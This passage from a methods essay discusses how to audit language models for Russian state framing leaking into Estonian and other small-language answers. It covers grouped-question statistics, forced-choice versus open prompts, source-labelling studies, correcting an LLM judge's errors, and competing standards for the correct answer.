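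Questions about the same narrative also resemble each other. The Estonian benchmark has 75 questions but only 14 narratives, so the narrative may be the better unit of analysis. In Miller's data, allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. The usual correction becomes unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard confidence intervals in tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they can also fail for grouped questions. An audit with 14 narratives could still detect a large effect, but a narrow confidence interval would overstate its precision.

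### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where Russian framing should appear | Leakage score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage from Russian | In Russian, and more in Estonian than in Icelandic | Positive |
| Home-language effect alone | Mostly in Russian | Near zero |
| English default | At the English rate in both small languages | Near zero |
| Weak language skills | In both small languages, among errors that favour no side | Near zero |
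| Data voids in web search | More in Estonian, but mainly with search on | Positive only with search on |
| Safety rules | No fixed pattern, but refusals and omissions differ by language | Near zero if the rules treat both small languages alike |
| Estonian writers who share Moscow's view | In Russian, and more in Estonian than in Icelandic | Positive |

The explanations in the first and last rows predict the same result, so a positive score cannot establish whether the framing originated in Russian or in Estonia. The last explanation applies to few subjects in Estonian, but in Belarusian it would be a serious alternative on almost every political question, because Belarusian state journalists often agree with Moscow.

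A positive score also does not show that state media are responsible, since ordinary Russian writers share some of the government's views. Researchers could compare narratives found almost only in state outlets with those that private Russian blogs and forums also repeat. If only the second group leaks, the amount of Russian text matters more than the state's control of the press.

Refusals need a separate category. If a model refuses half of the Estonian questions on narrative topics and none of the Icelandic ones, counting refusals as answers free of Russian framing would lower S and hide leakage in the answers it did give. Dropping the refusals would leave an easier set of Estonian questions. Reporting the score both ways shows how much it depends on this choice.

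### Fixed choices and open answers

Most tests of models' political views make the model choose from a list. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends this format as consistent and practical for comparisons in a study with millions of answers, where open answers would take far too much computing. Fixed choices also don't need a judge to interpret them, which matters in languages that judges read poorly.

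But the format can change the answer. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the options of the Political Compass Test without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Most of the invalid answers they examined gave arguments for both sides. They then compared forced choices by GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model with the same models' open answers, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed when writing freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition, which suggests that choosing from the list made the models more likely to agree.

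Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may be steadier. But in a leakage audit, even a small error is worrying because of its direction. If a list of answer options encourages agreement more in languages the model knows less well, and the statements express Moscow's view, a forced-choice audit would appear to find Russian framing in every small language. The control language would reveal this error, and so would pairing each statement with its opposite, as Ko did in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*.

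Open-ended answers are better than forced-choice ones for studying framing because they show what a model leaves out. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on what users do with them and limiting claims to the setting tested. In an Estonian audit, auditors could ask the model for a school essay about 1940 as well as a direct answer. They could also run a small forced-choice test to check the judge.

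### Territorial disputes and recipes

An older benchmark, BorderLines, shows how to measure differences between languages without a judge. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, collected 251 disputed territories and asked which claimant each belongs to, in the claimants' languages and in English. The benchmark has 726 questions in 49 languages. Its bias measure compares how often a model names the country that controls a territory when asked in that country's language (Con) and in the other claimants' languages (Non):

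bias = (Con − Non) / Non.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other languages. Dividing the 13.7-point gap by the second rate, Non, gives a bias of about 22%. Asking the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper reduced the bias to 10%, and asking it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to 34%. Dividing by Non makes weak models look worse, since the same gap would give a bias of 69% if Non were only 20%. A score in percentage points, like the leakage score, avoids this.

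BorderLines measures something close to the home-language effect, because its questions about Crimea are in Russian and Ukrainian and those about Ceuta are in Spanish and Arabic. Asking about Crimea in Estonian, Kazakh and Icelandic would test for leakage. The existing questions were machine-translated from a template, which kept the wording constant but sometimes produced poor grammar and untranslated names in smaller languages, so native speakers would have to rewrite the questions.

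More recently, *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested eight models by hiding the political question inside an ordinary task, translating recipes. Each request was written in one of 17 languages and referred to the target language only through a word such as "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", so the model had to ask what was meant or guess. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight models produced translations into Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, while the Chinese models mostly chose a language without comment.

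The indirect approach has an advantage over direct questions because a recipe gives the model no hint of which political answer the user wants, but its results are harder to interpret. If a model takes a Ukrainian's "aggressor" to mean Russia, it is following the Ukrainian account, so this is not leakage of Moscow's framing. Russian was also the most frequent target other than English for almost every combination of model and word. Its lead was larger for pancakes, included as a culturally neutral dish, than for national dishes, so models may fall back on Russian when they lack other clues. Without the pancakes and the word "neighbour", a reader could have mistaken this default for a political judgment.

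The study also illustrates the problem with repeats. Its 15,680 responses cover only 1,568 combinations of prompt and model, each run ten times at temperature zero. Gorovaia and colleagues present their results as descriptive and calculate no significance tests, which is appropriate for such data.

### Labelling the outlet or the text

Several audits count how often chatbots cite outlets on a list of propaganda sites, but SWARM shows how much this method misses. In January 2024, Tonneau and colleagues collected search results for their twenty narratives from Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo, using slanted and neutral queries in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 388 of them (18%) supported the narrative. The share was 36% for Russian queries, 15% for Ukrainian and 10% for Polish, so a chatbot that searches in Russian is likely to find more such material.

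Matching pages against a list of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages flagged this way did not support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were a "boomerang" that hurt Europe more than Russia.

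A page that agrees with Moscow might repeat its argument or reach the same conclusion independently. Labeling pages only by content counts both as support, which overstates Russian influence, while labeling them by outlet understates it. Counts of state media in training data have the same limits. Auditors should label the text to study what users read, and also record the outlet if they want to know where the text originated.

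It is harder to judge whether a page supports a narrative for some narratives than for others. The coders disagreed on 25% of the pages about whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 4% of those about whether homosexuality weakens the Ukrainian army. When they disagreed, a third coder usually decided that the page did not support the narrative. The typical human mistake was therefore to treat discussion of a claim as support for it, and the smaller language models did the same.

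Scorers of chatbot answers could reduce this error by checking for specific features, not just giving an overall impression. For the question about 1940, they could record whether the answer mentions the ultimatum and the troops, whether it presents the parliament's application as the cause of the annexation, and whether it attributes that view to Moscow. An answer would count as Russian state framing if it omits the ultimatum and the troops and presents the application as the cause without attributing that view to anyone. An answer that reports Moscow's version in order to dispute it would not count as Russian state framing.

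### Correcting the judge

Forty narrative and forty neutral questions, each asked ten times in each of four languages under three search conditions, produce 9,600 answers per model. Native speakers cannot read them all, so an LLM judge has to score most of them. The judge should not know which language an answer was originally in. Translating the answers can hide this, as in the blinded comparisons by Waight and colleagues. But translation can also obscure the choice of a loaded noun, so people should score a sample of the Estonian originals too. In SWARM, models did about equally well with translations and originals, but this may not hold for Estonian, which has less text online than the languages tested there.

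LLM judges are least reliable in smaller languages, where researchers most need them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that eight never compared the judge with human ratings or known answers. Others checked the judge only in English and then relied on it in other languages. One study in the review found that GPT-4 gave higher scores than human raters when the raters disagreed, especially in languages with little text or a non-Latin script.

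If people label a sample of the answers, researchers can correct the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of slanted answers that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it correctly passes. One small model tested on SWARM, GPT-5-nano, caught 76% of the supporting pages, and its specificity works out at about 91%. Applied to the invented example, these figures give the following corrected rates:

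| Topics | Estonian | Icelandic | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | 31% | 13% | 18 points |
| Neutral | 3% | 0% | 3 points |

Correcting for the judge's errors raises the leakage estimate from 10 to 15 points, because most of the apparent framing on neutral topics was false alarms and the judge had missed about a quarter of the real cases. The correction also widens the interval, and the limited sample used to measure those errors widens it further. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a weaker judge, estimating a single rate to within five points either way takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judged answers. An audit would need a set of labels about that size in each language.

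Using one set of labels for all languages would be cheaper but risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when a judge is better at assessing one model than another, a shared correction can make the worse model look better, with an interval that seems to confirm it. The same could happen between languages. Suppose that the true rates on narrative topics are 30% in Estonian and 20% in Icelandic, and that there is no Russian framing on neutral topics. The true leakage is 10 points. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.4 in Estonian and 0.8 in Icelandic, the uncorrected score is

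0.4 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −4 points.

The audit would then report that Estonian is better protected than Icelandic. Such a large difference is less likely with a control language of similar size, because the judge probably reads both languages about equally well. Comparing Estonian directly with English does not reduce this risk.

The formula also treats the human labels as correct. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends documenting who the raters are. This is particularly important for political framing because Estonian historians in Tartu and Estonian-speaking teachers in Narva, a mostly Russian-speaking city, might disagree about which answers sound slanted.

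### Tracing the source in open models

When developers publish both a model and its training data, researchers can search the Estonian part of the data for translated Russian state articles. Software can compare passages by meaning instead of wording by converting each one to a list of numbers, so that passages about the same thing in similar terms get similar numbers. The search will also return articles that refute the Russian state narrative, so native speakers would have to read a sample and record which passages support it. Dates and links could then help show whether a passage was translated from Russian or written in Estonia, which would distinguish the cases in the first and last rows of the table of predictions.

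If the framing is common in the Estonian data, the text route is a plausible explanation. If it is rare there and still appears in the model's answers, transfer becomes more likely. Few developers of leading models release their training data, so researchers often have to search a public corpus instead, which weakens the conclusion.

Continued pretraining can test both routes directly. A team could adapt study 3 by Waight and colleagues and train separate copies of one open model on:

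- Russian state articles in Russian.
- Estonian translations of the same articles.
- Other Russian news matched by topic, date and length.
- Estonian translations of that other news.

All copies would then get the same post-training and answer the same questions in Estonian and Icelandic. If the first copy uses more state framing in Estonian than the third does, the framing has transferred from Russian. The difference between the second and fourth copies measures the text route. If the first copy's Icelandic answers shift as much as its Estonian ones, the transfer is general, and the leakage score for commercial models will not detect it.

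Post-training needs a separate test. Bladon and Bent (2026), cited by Gorovaia and colleagues, found that much geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. Running the audit on an open model before and after post-training would show how much each stage contributes to the score. A model without post-training does not reliably answer questions, so the team would have to give it the opening of an article about 1940 and let it continue the text.

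### Which answer should count as right

An auditor needs a description of Moscow's framing to compute the leakage score, but doesn't need to decide whose account is correct. That decision is necessary for ranking models or judging whether a developer should change an answer, and researchers have used three different standards to make it.

One standard for an audit is that a model should give the same answer in every language. Li and colleagues, who built BorderLines, accept that a model may adapt to a user's cultural norms, but they object when it adapts its answers on territorial claims, where accepting one side's claim means rejecting the other's. They think a model deepens the division between the two sides when it tells each side what that side expects to hear. This standard is also easy to apply, because researchers can measure agreement between languages without knowing the right answer.

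Agreement between languages is a poor measure of quality. In Ko's test of ten questions about Taiwan, Qwen3 Max was perfectly consistent because it failed every question in both languages. Ko therefore multiplies consistency by the lower of the two languages' scores. This gives Qwen3 Max a zero, but it requires a standard for what counts as a pass. Some answers should differ between languages, such as the age at which a child gets a vaccine. Since most training text is in English, a developer who aims only for consistency will probably spread the English account to every language.

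The second standard is expert consensus. It works well for documented events, such as the Soviet ultimatum of June 1940, and it can contradict any government's position, including that of the user's own. It also lets an auditor mark a disputed question as disputed. But someone has to choose the experts, and a panel chosen by one state will look partisan to its neighbour. Experts can also agree on the facts without settling the question. Israel controls the Golan Heights, but most states regard the territory as Syrian, so the right answer depends on whether "belongs to" means control or legal sovereignty. BorderLines takes its answers from Wikipedia and lists no single controlling country for 90 of its 251 territories.

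The third standard is the community's own account. Its supporters can argue that a language carries its speakers' collective memory, and that a model which calls the events of 1940 a "joining" in Estonian overrides the people whose language it is. This standard also gives small communities a say, which relying on English-speaking experts or a consistency rule would not. Ko applies a version of it by using the Taiwanese government's position as the reference in both languages.

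A community's account can be wrong, as it was when a small group slanted Croatian Wikipedia's articles on the Second World War. It can also exclude people, such as the many residents of Estonia who grew up with a Russian-language version of the country's history. Where the press is controlled, outsiders may not be able to tell what the community thinks.

The three standards suit different parts of an answer. Whether Soviet troops entered Estonia in June 1940 should not depend on the language of the question, and historians can settle it. There is a strong case for following Estonian usage on which noun an Estonian text uses for what followed, and on whether the text begins in Moscow or in Tallinn. Auditors could therefore score facts against expert consensus and wording against local usage, and publish the two results separately. For Belarusian, they would need at least two versions of local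 usage, one from the state press and one from independent media in exile, because relying on a single score would mean taking a side in a dispute among Belarusians.
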